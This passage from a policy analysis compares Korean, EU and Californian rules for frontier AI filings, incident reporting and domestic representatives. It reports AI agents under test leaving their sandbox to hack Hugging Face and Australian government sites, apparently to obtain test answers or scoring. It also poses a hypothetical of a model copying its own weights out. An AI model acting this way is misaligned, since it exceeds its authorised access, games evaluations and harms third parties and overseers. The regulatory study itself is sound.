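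Publication lets outsiders check a company's promises against its conduct. If C promises outside testing for every release in its framework but mentions none in its September transparency report, any reader can notice and alert the Attorney General. Researchers can also try the released model to see whether its safeguards work as well as C claims. They can't check whether C ran a study with 100 volunteers or left out an unfavourable result, but the AI Office could request the underlying data.

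The EU arrangement is the best of the three in principle, because officials get the full text and the public may get a summary. Its weakness is that signatories are the first to judge whether a summary is necessary. California requires publication in all cases but gives the state little to compare the published material with. Korea gets less information than either, at least until the Notice specifies what the file must contain.

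In practice, MSIT and the Korean public can also read what C publishes for California. According to 김, New York's law will also require companies to publish safety policies and transparency reports from 2027, so similar documents should become more common. These documents will not cover a developer that sells only in South Korea.

### Whether one set of documents could serve all three

C could write most of the material once, starting from the EU Model Report because it is the most detailed of the three. C could then remove sensitive details to produce a public version, which could also serve as the Californian transparency report if C added the release date, languages, restrictions and contact details. C could use largely the same safety framework in the EU and California, but would need to check every promise in it because SB 53 makes the published framework binding.

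The Korean file would need its own supplement covering smaller infringements of privacy or equality. The August 2026 draft includes these in its definition of risk, but an EU report might barely cover them because it concentrates on systemic risks. The supplement would also describe the system for handling accidents and explain why the model meets the three conditions in the decree. It should also include safety tests in Korean.

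MSIT could make most of the necessary changes in the Notice. It could accept a report written for another regulator, together with the supplement, in place of its own forms. It could also replace the "new risk" trigger with one closer to the EU's, so that a company has to file again when a discovery undermines its reasons for keeping the model available. And it could say who may read the file and how it will protect trade secrets, which would give companies less reason to send vague summaries.

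The Korean rules offer some precedent for accepting foreign reports. Baker Botts reports that, for high-impact AI, the draft decree recognised substantially similar measures a company had taken under other laws. This may refer only to other Korean laws, so the Notice would have to name foreign reports explicitly.

Accepting existing documents would also weaken part of BSA's case for delay. BSA warns that companies would waste resources on documentation and risk assessments for a Notice that MSIT may soon revise. That objection is fair if companies must prepare a new set of documents for Korea, but weaker if they can submit a copy of an existing report with a short supplement.

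A duty to publish would be harder to add. Article 32 lets the minister decide how companies carry out their safety work and what they submit, but it doesn't mention publication, so a Notice requiring publication would probably exceed the minister's powers. The National Assembly could amend the Act to require a public summary of each file. In the meantime, MSIT could publish an annual overview of how many files it had received and what kinds of risk they described, without revealing any company's secrets.

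Korea should still keep its own form as an option, because LG or another Korean developer may reach the threshold with a model it offers only in Korea, and it would then have no European report to copy.

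## Reporting safety incidents

Developers file incident reports to tell the regulator that something has gone wrong with their AI, ideally while there is still time to limit the damage, whereas their routine filings describe what might go wrong. The AI Basic Act sets no deadline for incident reports. The deadlines are in the Safety Notice, and this section describes those in the August 2026 draft. None of them was binding in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face.

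### Three reports in sixteen days

Article 8(3) of the August draft, as BSA sets it out, requires three reports to MSIT:

- a report that an incident has occurred, within 24 hours of becoming aware of it;
- a report on the initial response, within 7 days of the first report;
- a report on how the company handled the incident, within 15 days of the first report.

The last of these must cover the cause, the scale of the harm, the follow-up measures (including the removal of any remaining risk) and a plan to prevent a repeat. BSA doesn't say what the first two must contain.

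According to the Korean version of BSA's submission, the 7-day and 15-day deadlines both run from the date of the first report. A company that learns of an incident at 10 a.m. on 1 March must make its first report by 10 a.m. on 2 March. Its later reports are due on 9 and 17 March if it first reports on 2 March, or a day earlier if it first reports on 1 March.

The September 2025 draft gave companies seven days to report a serious incident, according to Baker Botts. MSIT shortened the deadline in the new draft, possibly because of the Hugging Face break-in, which happened a few weeks before BSA commented on that draft. BSA doesn't report the ministry's reasons.

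It is also debatable whether the Act lets MSIT require these reports. MSIT can argue that reporting an accident is part of responding to it, or that the report is one of the "results" that companies must submit under Article 32. Both arguments are reasonable, but a 24-hour deadline is a heavy duty to base on the word "results", which more naturally describes a periodic filing. BSA calls incident reporting an "additional" obligation but does not dispute the minister's power to impose it.

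### What counts as an incident in the Korean draft

Article 2(4) of the August draft covers incidents in which "a risk is actually realized" or serious harm to public safety arises. Either must result from a malfunction of the AI or a similar cause. Article 2(1) defines risk broadly, to include any infringement of fundamental rights.

Only the second kind of incident has to be serious. The definition of risk treats severity as something to measure but sets no minimum. Read literally, the first kind includes a chatbot's false statement that damages one person's reputation, since the constitution protects reputation. BSA says the draft clearly sets a high threshold, which it supports, but also warns that companies would have to report every risk that materialises, however minor. The draft's wording fits that warning better than it fits the claim of a high threshold.

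The definition may also be too narrow, because "malfunction" is a poor description of misuse. If a user gets past the safeguards and obtains real help with a weapon, the model has done exactly what the user asked. "Or a similar cause" probably covers this case, but the Notice should mention misuse explicitly.

The definition also seems to leave out near misses, including some that would matter more to MSIT than most defamatory answers. For example, if a developer catches a model copying its own parameters to an outside server and stops the transfer in time, no one's rights have been infringed and the public is unharmed.

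### The European and Californian deadlines

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". The article doesn't specify a number of days, but the Code of Practice sets deadlines that vary by the kind of harm.

BSA compares the Korean draft with Article 73 of the EU Act instead. That article covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. It generally requires incidents to be reported within 15 days, but the limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Code's deadlines are similar, but it adds a 5-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, which matters most for AI agents.

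SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Because the 15 days start at discovery, a developer that is slow to notice an incident can report it months after it happened and still meet the deadline. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill instead counts the 15 days from the incident itself.

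| | South Korea (August 2026 draft) | European Union (Code of Practice) | California (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report | 24 hours | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
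| Time runs from | Awareness of the incident | Awareness that the model was involved | Discovery of the incident |
| Further reports | 7 days after the first | At least every four weeks until resolved | Optional amendments |
| Final report | 15 days after the first | Within 60 days of resolution | None |

New York's law will allow 72 hours for reporting serious safety incidents, according to 김. Korea's first deadline would be the shortest of the four for most incidents. Its final deadline is also much shorter than the EU's, which starts only once the incident is over.

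California has by far the narrowest definition. A critical safety incident must be one of four things:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury (BSA's summary adds property damage);
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

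The fourth type of incident is the only one that doesn't require actual harm. It excludes deception during an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour, so a developer doesn't have to report that its model lied in such a test.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face runs a platform where researchers and companies share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber-intelligence agency, wrote that the test involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, and that the models accessed Hugging Face while trying to complete it. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack. It said the agents were essentially trying to steal the answers to the test, but METR, an independent evaluator that investigated, thought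 they were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored it.

OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company. KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without help, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

**California.** Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. LawAI found that the first three of the four categories didn't apply, because the agents had caused nothing like the required deaths, injuries or financial damage. It thought the fourth might apply, but doubted it.

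SB 53 did not cover the incident because its definition of harm is so demanding. The testing exception might not have applied, because it covers only evaluations designed to bring out deception of the developer, and OpenAI designed this one to bring out hacking. But someone would still have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI, rather than merely doing something it hadn't noticed, and that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. It didn't matter that one of the models was an internal prototype, because SB 53 covers internal use.

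OpenAI disclosed the break-in anyway. It then asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks it was a mistake to settle for a narrower law than his vetoed 2024 bill (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

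**European Union.** The Code fits the case much better. An attack on another company's servers is a serious cybersecurity breach on any ordinary reading, so OpenAI, which has signed the Code, would have had five days to report it. A provider that hadn't signed could argue that it had nothing to report, because the Act's definition lists only death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. A break-in that exposed personal data might count as a breach of fundamental-rights law, but one that exposed only test answers probably wouldn't.

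It is disputed whether the EU AI Act covers testing. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of a model before it is placed on the market, but the exclusion doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI meant to run a closed test, and its agents turned it into a real attack. It would be odd if a developer's failure to contain a test kept the incident outside the law. The exclusion is also harder to invoke if one of the models was already on sale in the EU. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. An attack by unreleased models alone is the most obvious example of one that might not be reportable.

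The AI Office has acted as though it has jurisdiction. OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents about their agents' break-ins, but the office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a blog post that relays a Euronews report.

OpenAI's reporting of other incidents has been uneven. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about agents that allegedly took control of a German website in May (The Brussels Times, *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*, 2026). But a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Euractiv notes that the Act isn't entirely clear about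 how serious an incident must be to require a report. A company acting in good faith could report one of these incidents and not the other, although the Code's wording leaves it less room to do so.

**South Korea.** Even if the August draft had been in force, a deadline would have applied only if the models met the decree's three conditions, MSIT treated an unreleased prototype as covered, which is uncertain, and the incident had a connection with Korea. Baker Botts says the draft decree extended the law to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market. Korean developers, including LG, share models on Hugging Face, so an attack on it could affect them, but a few days of intrusion on foreign servers is a weak basis for jurisdiction.

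If the draft did apply, the break-in would probably count as an incident if the agents read anyone's private data or damaged property. If they only looked for test answers, the case for counting it would be weaker. It is easier to call the agents' escape from the test environment a malfunction than to call their hacking skill one. As BSA quotes it, the draft has no exception for testing, and its definition of risk covers the whole AI lifecycle. An event during an evaluation should therefore count as much as one after release.

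### When the clock would have started

Suppose Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on 10 July and OpenAI realised at noon on 14 July that its own agents were responsible. These dates are invented, but the actual gap was also several days. The first report would be due by noon on 15 July under the Korean draft, on 19 July under the Code, and on 29 July in California, if the incident qualified there.

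None of these deadlines runs from 10 July, because OpenAI didn't yet know. Hugging Face, the victim, knew about the attack, but neither the Korean draft nor the EU Code obliges a victim to report. California at least lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the state, so Hugging Face could have reported this one if it had known that a frontier model was behind it. Under the Code, signatories should look for signs of incidents in places such as news reports and research papers, and make it easy for users and other companies to report problems to them.

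It is harder to say what OpenAI would have had to know for the 24 hours to start because, as BSA points out, the Korean draft doesn't specify whether suspicion, reasonable belief or confirmation is enough. OpenAI might have noticed strange network traffic on 12 July, strongly suspected its agents on 13 July and confirmed their involvement on 14 July. The Code is clearer, since it covers cases where a signatory suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model led to the harm. On these facts, the EU deadline would be 18 July.

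The draft also doesn't specify who must report. In this case it would clearly be OpenAI, which both built and ran the agents. If a Korean bank had been running them, the bank would probably have learned of the problem first, while OpenAI would have had the Article 32 duties. BSA is right that a developer shouldn't be liable for failing to report an incident no one told it about. But a developer can require its business customers to tell it about incidents, and the Notice could make that part of the monitoring system the Act already requires.

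### What Australia was not told

In June 2026, OpenAI's models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation, as the company admitted in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). One of the websites was a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The models didn't reach individuals' medical records, according to Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026).

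*OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the breaches in August and told the Australian authorities in September, through a general email address. By then almost three months had passed since the intrusions, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese publicly complained about the delay. A government review, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, found the timing and method of the disclosure inadequate, but called OpenAI's later cooperation constructive. It recommended that the government consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents. The government accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

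A 24-hour rule would have brought the notification forward from September to August, but it couldn't have shortened the time from June to August, when OpenAI didn't know what its models had done. Enforcing only the deadline would reward companies for not monitoring their models. To shorten the earlier period, a law has to make developers monitor their models during testing, which Article 32 arguably does through its duty to monitor for accidents.

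The report would also have to reach someone who could use it. The Korean draft sends it to MSIT, which would have helped if the agents had entered a Korean ministry's website, but BSA's account mentions no duty to tell the victim or another government. If every country except Australia had the same rule, OpenAI could have complied with all of them without telling the Australian government. The Notice could fix most of this by requiring the developer to warn identifiable victims at the same time as it reports to MSIT.

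### Whether 24 hours is too short

BSA wants MSIT to give companies more time to file the first report, start the reporting period only when a company has confirmed that a reportable incident occurred, and limit reportable incidents to specified severe harms, such as death, serious physical injury or major property damage. It also wants companies to file the final report "as soon as practicable", with no fixed deadline.

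The worry about over-reporting is justified. Suppose a covered chatbot has 10 million conversations a day in Korea, and one in a million contains a false statement that damages someone's reputation. If the company finds them all, that is 10 incidents a day. At three reports per incident, MSIT would receive about 11,000 reports a year from one product. Nearly all of them would be useless for preventing a disaster, and officials could easily overlook one that was useful.

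But BSA's list of harms would be too narrow. The Australian intrusion didn't kill or injure anyone, and the known facts about it and the Hugging Face break-in don't show major property damage. Both would probably fall outside the list, just as the Hugging Face case fell outside SB 53. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, Ziosi (2026) writes that California still has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. MSIT would do better to require reports of serious harm, plus two kinds of event regardless of harm: unauthorised access to someone else's computers, and a model's escape from its developer's control. Early warning is most useful in those two cases because the same model may be running elsewhere and the next target may be less alert than Hugging Face was.

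BSA's proposal on confirmation has a similar weakness, because a company can postpone its duty to report by investigating slowly if only confirmation counts. Companies need a defined starting point, but a first suspicion is too early, since most odd log entries turn out not to be incidents. The EU's test of reasonable likelihood avoids both problems, and the large developers that signed the Code already know it.

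BSA is right that the EU's frontier rules and SB 53 normally allow more than 24 hours, but cybersecurity rules are also a relevant comparison. South Korea's law on information networks gives online service providers 24 hours to report a hacking incident. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 and a final report about a month later. Large software companies, including many of BSA's members, already have staff on call to meet deadlines like these. BSA itself notes that many AI safety incidents fall within companies' existing cybersecurity procedures, and it asks MSIT to let companies use those procedures to deal with remaining risks and prevent a repeat. MSIT should agree, but this overlap also makes a 24-hour first report less of a burden than BSA suggests.

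The burden of reporting depends mostly on what the first report must contain. A developer might need perhaps an hour to write that agents under test have entered another company's servers, that it has shut them down and that it doesn't yet know the cause. If the first report also had to estimate the harm, writing it would pull engineers away from stopping the incident, as BSA fears. MSIT could limit the first report to a few basic facts and say that an honest mistake in it isn't a violation.

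Korea has little reason to apply the 24-hour deadline to every incident. If a developer discovers that its model gives worse answers to people with regional accents, MSIT gains almost nothing by learning of it the next day instead of two weeks later. Korea could grade its deadlines, as the Code does, keeping 24 hours for attacks still in progress, loss of control and threats to life, and allowing 15 days for most infringements of rights.

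BSA has the better argument about the final report. Fifteen days may be enough to explain why a filter failed, but probably not to reconstruct what hundreds of agents did and why, or to show that the remaining risk is gone. A company forced to name a cause by then might name the most convenient one. But "as soon as practicable" could let a company delay the report indefinitely, so MSIT could turn the 15-day report into a progress report and set the final deadline at 60 days after the incident ends, as in the EU.

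## The domestic representative for foreign companies

Article 36 of the AI Basic Act requires some foreign companies to appoint a domestic representative, a person or firm in Korea that acts for them before MSIT. The ministry needs this local contact to enforce filing and reporting deadlines because the developers most likely to meet the Article 32 conditions have their headquarters in the United States, where Korean officials can't inspect an office or demand a file in person.

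### How far the Act reaches abroad

Article 4 applies the Act to conduct outside Korea that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. 이 (2026), a lawyer at the Seoul firm Yoon & Yang, explains in the column *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?* that a company with its servers and offices elsewhere is still covered if it offers its service in Korean or earns money from Korean users.

A foreign developer that meets the three conditions for high-performance AI has the Article 32 duties whether or not it needs a representative. The representative only makes those duties easier to enforce. If a company in California ignored a Korean order, MSIT could fine it but would struggle to collect, because courts generally don't enforce another country's administrative penalties.

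The Act less clearly applies to a developer that publishes a model's parameters for free download and sells nothing in Korea. Korean companies might build popular products on the model, and so the model would indirectly affect Korean users. The wording of Article 4 seems broad enough to cover this, although both of 이's examples involve companies that deal directly with Korean users.

### The four tests

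Article 36 covers AI business operators that have no address or place of business in Korea and meet criteria in the Enforcement Decree. Article 29 of the decree, as 이 sets it out, contains four tests, and a company that meets any one of them must appoint a representative:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won in the previous year;
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won in the previous year;
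- an average of at least 1 million users a day in Korea over the last three months of the previous year;
- a past fine for disobeying an MSIT order to stop or correct a violation.

English summaries often omit the fourth test, but the International Trade Administration includes it.

Companies convert their revenue into won at the year's average exchange rate, so a change in the rate can determine whether they must appoint a representative. The International Trade Administration equates 1 trillion won with $662 million, while *Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule* (Lee, 2026) equates it with $751 million. Revenue of $700 million would be about 1.06 trillion won at the first rate and 0.93 trillion at the second.

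Total revenue seems to mean worldwide revenue, since Asia Business Daily described the test in the draft decree as based on the headquarters' sales. Whether AI revenue also means worldwide revenue is less clear. Developer B from the earlier comparison earns $50 million a year, or about 75 billion won. Suppose all of that comes from AI services. If worldwide revenue counts, B's AI revenue is over seven times the threshold. If only Korean sales count and B makes 5% of its sales in Korea, its AI revenue is about 3.8 billion won and it doesn't need a representative.

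This also affects how lenient the thresholds are. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* argues that they spare all but the largest technology companies. That fairly describes the total-revenue test, and a million daily users in one country is also a lot. But the AI-revenue threshold of 10 billion won is only about $6.6 million, which many AI start-ups earn worldwide, so the criticism holds only if that test is limited to revenue from Korea.

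### Companies that already have a Seoul office

OpenAI opened a Seoul office in September 2025 (안, 2026, *오픈AI코리아 총괄 "韓 기업용 챗GPT 이용자 1년 새 28배 늘어"*), and Anthropic followed in June 2026 (Nam, 2026, *Anthropic opens Seoul office to expand ties with Korean AI ecosystem*). Both might therefore seem exempt from a rule for companies without a Korean address.

MSIT disagrees. A ministry official told ZDNet Korea in August 2026 that who actually runs the service matters more than whether the company has a Korean subsidiary. If the overseas headquarters runs it, the company may still need a representative.

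This reading makes legal sense for a subsidiary, which is a separate legal person, so its address isn't its parent's. It is harder to defend for a branch, which is part of the foreign company and seems to be a "place of business" in the ordinary sense. The International Trade Administration describes the duty as particularly relevant to American companies "without a local entity", which could lead a company to conclude wrongly that its Korean subsidiary exempts it.

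### What the representative does and who is liable

The representative has three tasks, according to 이:

- submitting the Article 32 results to MSIT;
- asking MSIT to confirm whether a product is high-impact AI;
- supporting the company's safety measures for high-impact AI, which includes checking that the documents are accurate and up to date.

For high-impact AI, the representative's job includes checking documents, which supports 이's conclusion that the role involves more than passing them on. Under Article 32, however, the representative's only task is to submit the results, so it could apparently forward a frontier developer's file without reading it.

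The list doesn't mention incident reports, so they are covered only if they count as "results" under Article 32, which is debatable. Korea's privacy law is clearer. According to the text on Prighter's *Designation of Domestic Agents* page, the agent does the work of a privacy officer, reports data breaches and submits documents to the authorities. The AI list has no equivalent duty to submit documents, so MSIT may be unable to make a representative hand them over for an investigation.

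The list also omits the transparency duties. A foreign company's representative will therefore have almost nothing to do if the company's only AI product in Korea is a chatbot that was trained with too little compute for Article 32 and isn't used in a high-impact field.

The representative can be an individual or a company and doesn't have to be Korean, but needs an address or place of business in Korea. 이 writes that MSIT's help desk for the Act also expects the representative to communicate well in Korean. The foreign company must send the ministry an official letter with the representative's name, address, telephone number and email address, and publish the same details on its website.

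If the representative breaks the law while carrying out these tasks, Article 36(3) treats the breach as the foreign company's own. Suppose developer C appoints a law firm in Seoul, and the firm forgets to submit C's Article 32 results. C is in breach, even if it sent the firm a complete file in good time. A company that never appoints a representative risks a fine of 20 million won.

### A mismatch with Article 32

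The tests for whether a foreign company needs a domestic representative measure its size, while the Article 32 conditions concern its AI. The table applies both sets of criteria to four foreign companies without a Korean address. It uses a rate of 1,510 won to the dollar and assumes that worldwide AI revenue counts.

| Foreign company | Article 32 duties | Representative |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up with a model trained on 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, $5 million in revenue and 200,000 daily users in Korea | Yes, if the model meets the other two conditions | No |
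| Developer B: same compute, $50 million in revenue, all from AI | Same as the start-up | Yes, because of its AI revenue |
| Developer C: same compute, $5 billion in revenue | Same as the start-up | Yes, because of its total revenue |
| Hotel-booking group with $3 billion in revenue and a small chatbot built on another company's model | No | Yes, because of its total revenue |

The start-up's revenue is about 7.6 billion won, so it falls below every threshold. It must still assess its model's risks and submit the results from abroad, but MSIT has no representative in Korea to contact if they don't arrive. The hotel group must appoint a domestic representative even though it hasn't trained a model.

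A fast-growing company can also go without a representative at first, because the tests use figures from the previous year. Suppose a new company launches its first model in January 2027 and has 3 million daily users in Korea by February. It had no users or revenue in 2026, so it doesn't need a representative until 2028. But under the September 2025 draft of the Safety Notice, its first Article 32 file could be due in spring 2027.

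The fourth test doesn't help much because it applies only after MSIT has issued an order to a company abroad, established that the company disobeyed and imposed a fine. A representative is supposed to make those steps easier.

The mismatch probably arose because the government borrowed the thresholds from other laws. Asia Business Daily reported that the draft decree followed the privacy law and the Network Act, which regulates online services. Mondaq's *A Closer Look at Korea's Foundational AI Act* describes the AI-revenue test as an addition to the privacy law's criteria, but the Network Act already had a 10 billion won test for revenue from online services. Revenue and user numbers suit laws that protect consumers and their data, since a company with few customers can harm few of them, but they are less suitable for a law about dangerous capabilities.

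The government could correct this by requiring every foreign company with Article 32 duties to appoint a representative. It might not have to amend the Act, because Article 36 lets the decree set criteria based on the number of users, revenue "and the like", and the decree already includes one test unrelated to size. This would affect very few companies.

### The EU's authorised representative

Article 54 of the EU AI Act requires a provider established outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU, by written mandate, before it places a general-purpose model on the market there. The duty has no revenue or user threshold, so the start-up in the table would need a representative before its first sale.

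The EU representative also has more duties. It must verify that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and met its other obligations, including those for systemic-risk models. It must keep a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market, give the AI Office information on request and cooperate with any action the office takes. The office can deal with the representative in addition to the provider or in the provider's place.

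If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the mandate and immediately tell the AI Office why. Neither 이 nor Shin & Kim mentions a comparable duty in Korea. The EU rule makes the representative a modest check on the provider, and a sudden resignation gives the regulator a useful warning. But the resignation also removes the regulator's local contact when a problem emerges, and a representative that depends on the provider's fees has little reason to look for violations. A Korean law firm might find such a duty hard to reconcile with client confidentiality.

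The EU exempts providers from appointing a representative if they release their model under a free and open-source licence and publish its parameters, architecture and instructions for use. The exemption doesn't apply to systemic-risk models, so the developer of a very capable open model needs a representative even if it earns nothing from it. Korea has no open-source exception, but its thresholds can have a similar effect, because a developer that gives its model away may have little revenue, and people who use the model through another company's product may not count as the developer's own users.

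SB 53 doesn't require a representative. California has less need for one because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based there. The state's general company law requires outside companies that do business within California to name an agent to receive legal papers, but that agent has no role in AI safety. A Chinese developer that served Californians only over the internet might not need such an agent.

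### Why Korea depends on the representative more

No Korean developer is known to be near 10^26 FLOP, and Korea's plans suggest that most companies covered by Article 32 will be foreign for some time. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon told lawmakers on 6 October 2026 that the next stage of the programme to build Korean foundation models aims to come close to the open models in use worldwide, according to 서 and 안 (2026), in *'AI 대장동' 우려에…배경훈 부총리 "독파모 성과 내고 있다"*. Those models are some months behind the best closed ones. Bae said the government also wanted a separate frontier AI project. Nam (2026), in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*, reported that Ha Jung-woo of the presidential AI council called in August for a review of whether the existing programme could narrow the gap with frontier models.

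The EU also relies heavily on foreign developers, but its lower threshold probably covers at least one EU developer, the French company Mistral. In Korea, if foreign companies don't appoint representatives, MSIT could have no formal contact at any of the companies that Article 32 is most likely to cover.

### Who has appointed one

By 7 August 2026, more than six months after the Act took effect, only Anthropic had both appointed a representative and completed the filing, ZDNet Korea reported. Google had applied and was supplying further information. OpenAI was among the companies that had not completed the process. MSIT planned to meet the main foreign AI companies before the end of the year to ask about the delays and urge them to file.

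People in the industry told ZDNet Korea that the large companies had been discussing the Act with the ministry since before it took effect, so appointing a formal contact didn't seem urgent. They said some companies may also have been waiting for the rules to change. The first explanation is plausible, but informal talks are a poor substitute for a representative because they depend on the company's goodwill and the public can't see whom to contact.

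Korean experience with similar duties suggests that appointing a representative may not achieve much by itself. Before a stricter privacy rule took effect in October 2025, the privacy regulator checked foreign companies that had Korean subsidiaries. AliExpress, Temu, Airbnb, BYD and Oracle had appointed those subsidiaries as their agents. Sixteen others, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had appointed a law firm or another separate company, and the regulator advised them to switch. The amended privacy law requires a foreign company to use its Korean subsidiary if it has one. The Telecommunications Business Act has had a similar rule since 2023.

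The e-commerce law will require another representative from 21 January 2027. Lee reports that it will apply to foreign businesses with worldwide sales of at least 1 trillion won or an average of at least 1 million Korean users a month, and to some that have harmed consumers. The monthly user test is much easier to meet than the daily one in the AI decree. A service with 3 million monthly users who each use it on five days a month has about 500,000 users on an average day, so it would meet the e-commerce test but not the AI one. Korea's Fair Trade Commission explained its guidelines to Alibaba, Temu and OpenAI in October. The e-commerce law expressly includes legal notices and investigations in the representative's role.

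MSIT's rules may move in the same direction. The National Information Society Agency, a public body, has commissioned a study of who should need an AI representative and what the representative should do. The study could lead to changes in the decree. In May 2026, Cho In-cheol of the Democratic Party and others introduced a bill that would require companies to choose a Korean subsidiary first, report any change of representative, name a responsible person and keep a contact available at all times.

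For frontier AI, the permanent contact is probably the most useful of these proposals. MSIT can visit a subsidiary more easily than a company abroad that is represented by a law firm, but the subsidiary may employ mainly sales staff who know little about how the company trains or tests its models. If AI agents escape from a test in San Francisco, MSIT needs to reach an engineer who can stop them. The bill would therefore help most if it required the Korean contact to be able to reach such an engineer at any hour.

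## Supervision, fines and the Korean grace period

MSIT cannot immediately fine a foreign developer that has a representative in Seoul but ignores its Article 32 duties. It must first investigate the company and order it to comply. If the company disobeys the order, MSIT can fine it at most 30 million won (about $20,000). MSIT has also promised not to start this process until at least January 2027, except in extreme cases.

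### From suspicion to a fine

According to Shin & Kim, Article 40 lets the minister open an investigation after learning of an actual or suspected breach of the safety duties, or after receiving a report or complaint about one. A user, competitor or employee can therefore prompt an investigation even if there has been no accident. MSIT can demand documents and send officials into the company's offices. But it needs a reason to suspect a breach, and a missing filing may not provide one, because a developer that privately concludes its model doesn't meet one of the decree's three conditions files nothing, just like a company with no duties at all.

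If MSIT finds a breach, the Act lets it order the company to stop or correct it, whether or not the service is dangerous. Cooley describes this power more narrowly, as one to suspend a service that threatens safety. MSIT can clearly order a developer that has filed nothing to file. It could also argue that offering an unassessed model is itself the breach, and order the company to take the model offline until it has assessed it. A Korean court would probably ask why a filing deadline wasn't enough, because such orders have to be proportionate.

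Article 43 allows fines of up to 30 million won for three acts:

- failing to tell users in advance that a product runs on generative or high-impact AI;
- failing to appoint a domestic representative;
- disobeying an order to stop or correct a breach.

A breach of Article 32 isn't on the list. Bae, Kim & Lee (BKL) name the same three acts in a note on the draft decree, and Shin & Kim go through the sanctions for each duty and give none for Article 32. Jie reports that companies are fined only if they ignore an order, which is right for Article 32 but not for the first two acts on the list. Jie also reports that the law has no criminal penalties, but Article 42 provides for prison for people who leak secrets they learned through the presidential AI council.

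The Act also sets no fine for refusing to cooperate with an investigation. If a developer submits a two-page filing and then ignores MSIT's request for the tests behind it, MSIT would have to find some other breach before it could fine the developer, and it may need the test documents to find one. MSIT can more easily act against a developer that has filed nothing, because it can prove that breach from its own records once it has shown that the law covers the model.

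Under Korea's general law on administrative fines, a company that pays before the formal decision can get up to 20% off, which would reduce a 30 million won fine to as little as 24 million. If the company objects within 60 days, the fine loses effect until a court decides. MSIT could presumably issue a second order and fine the company again, but the Act has no penalty that grows with each day of noncompliance.

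### A grace period without an end date

When the Ministry of Science and ICT published the draft decree in November 2025, it promised at least one year without fines. By the time the Act took effect, the promise also covered investigations and corrective orders, according to the English version of Shin & Kim's note. This suspends the whole enforcement process for Article 32, since a fine can only follow a corrective order.

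MSIT will still investigate in very exceptional cases, where AI has caused a serious social problem such as a fatal accident or human rights abuses. This exception fits a medical device that kills a patient better than a frontier model, because Article 32 is meant to prompt action before harm occurs. The words "such as" would let MSIT investigate an incident in Korea like the Hugging Face break-in, which killed nobody, but a company could reasonably expect it not to.

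The grace period runs until at least 22 January 2027. Jie reports that officials may extend it, depending on international standards and market conditions. Since MSIT set a minimum length but no end date, it could also extend the period by continuing not to investigate. It is unclear whether MSIT will extend it.

The grace period is a ministry policy and does not change the Act, so the Article 32 duties have been binding since January 2026. The day after the period ends, MSIT could order any covered developer that has filed nothing to file. The grace period also does not bind a court hearing a damages claim from someone harmed by a model.

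The EU also left a year between the start of its duties for general-purpose models and the start of the Commission's power to enforce them. But the AI Act itself fixed both dates, and the Code of Practice came out before the duties began, so providers knew during that year what the Commission wanted. Korean developers have no final Safety Notice, so they deserve leniency about the content of a file, but that is little reason for MSIT not to ask whether a developer has assessed its risks at all.

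### What the EU and California can impose

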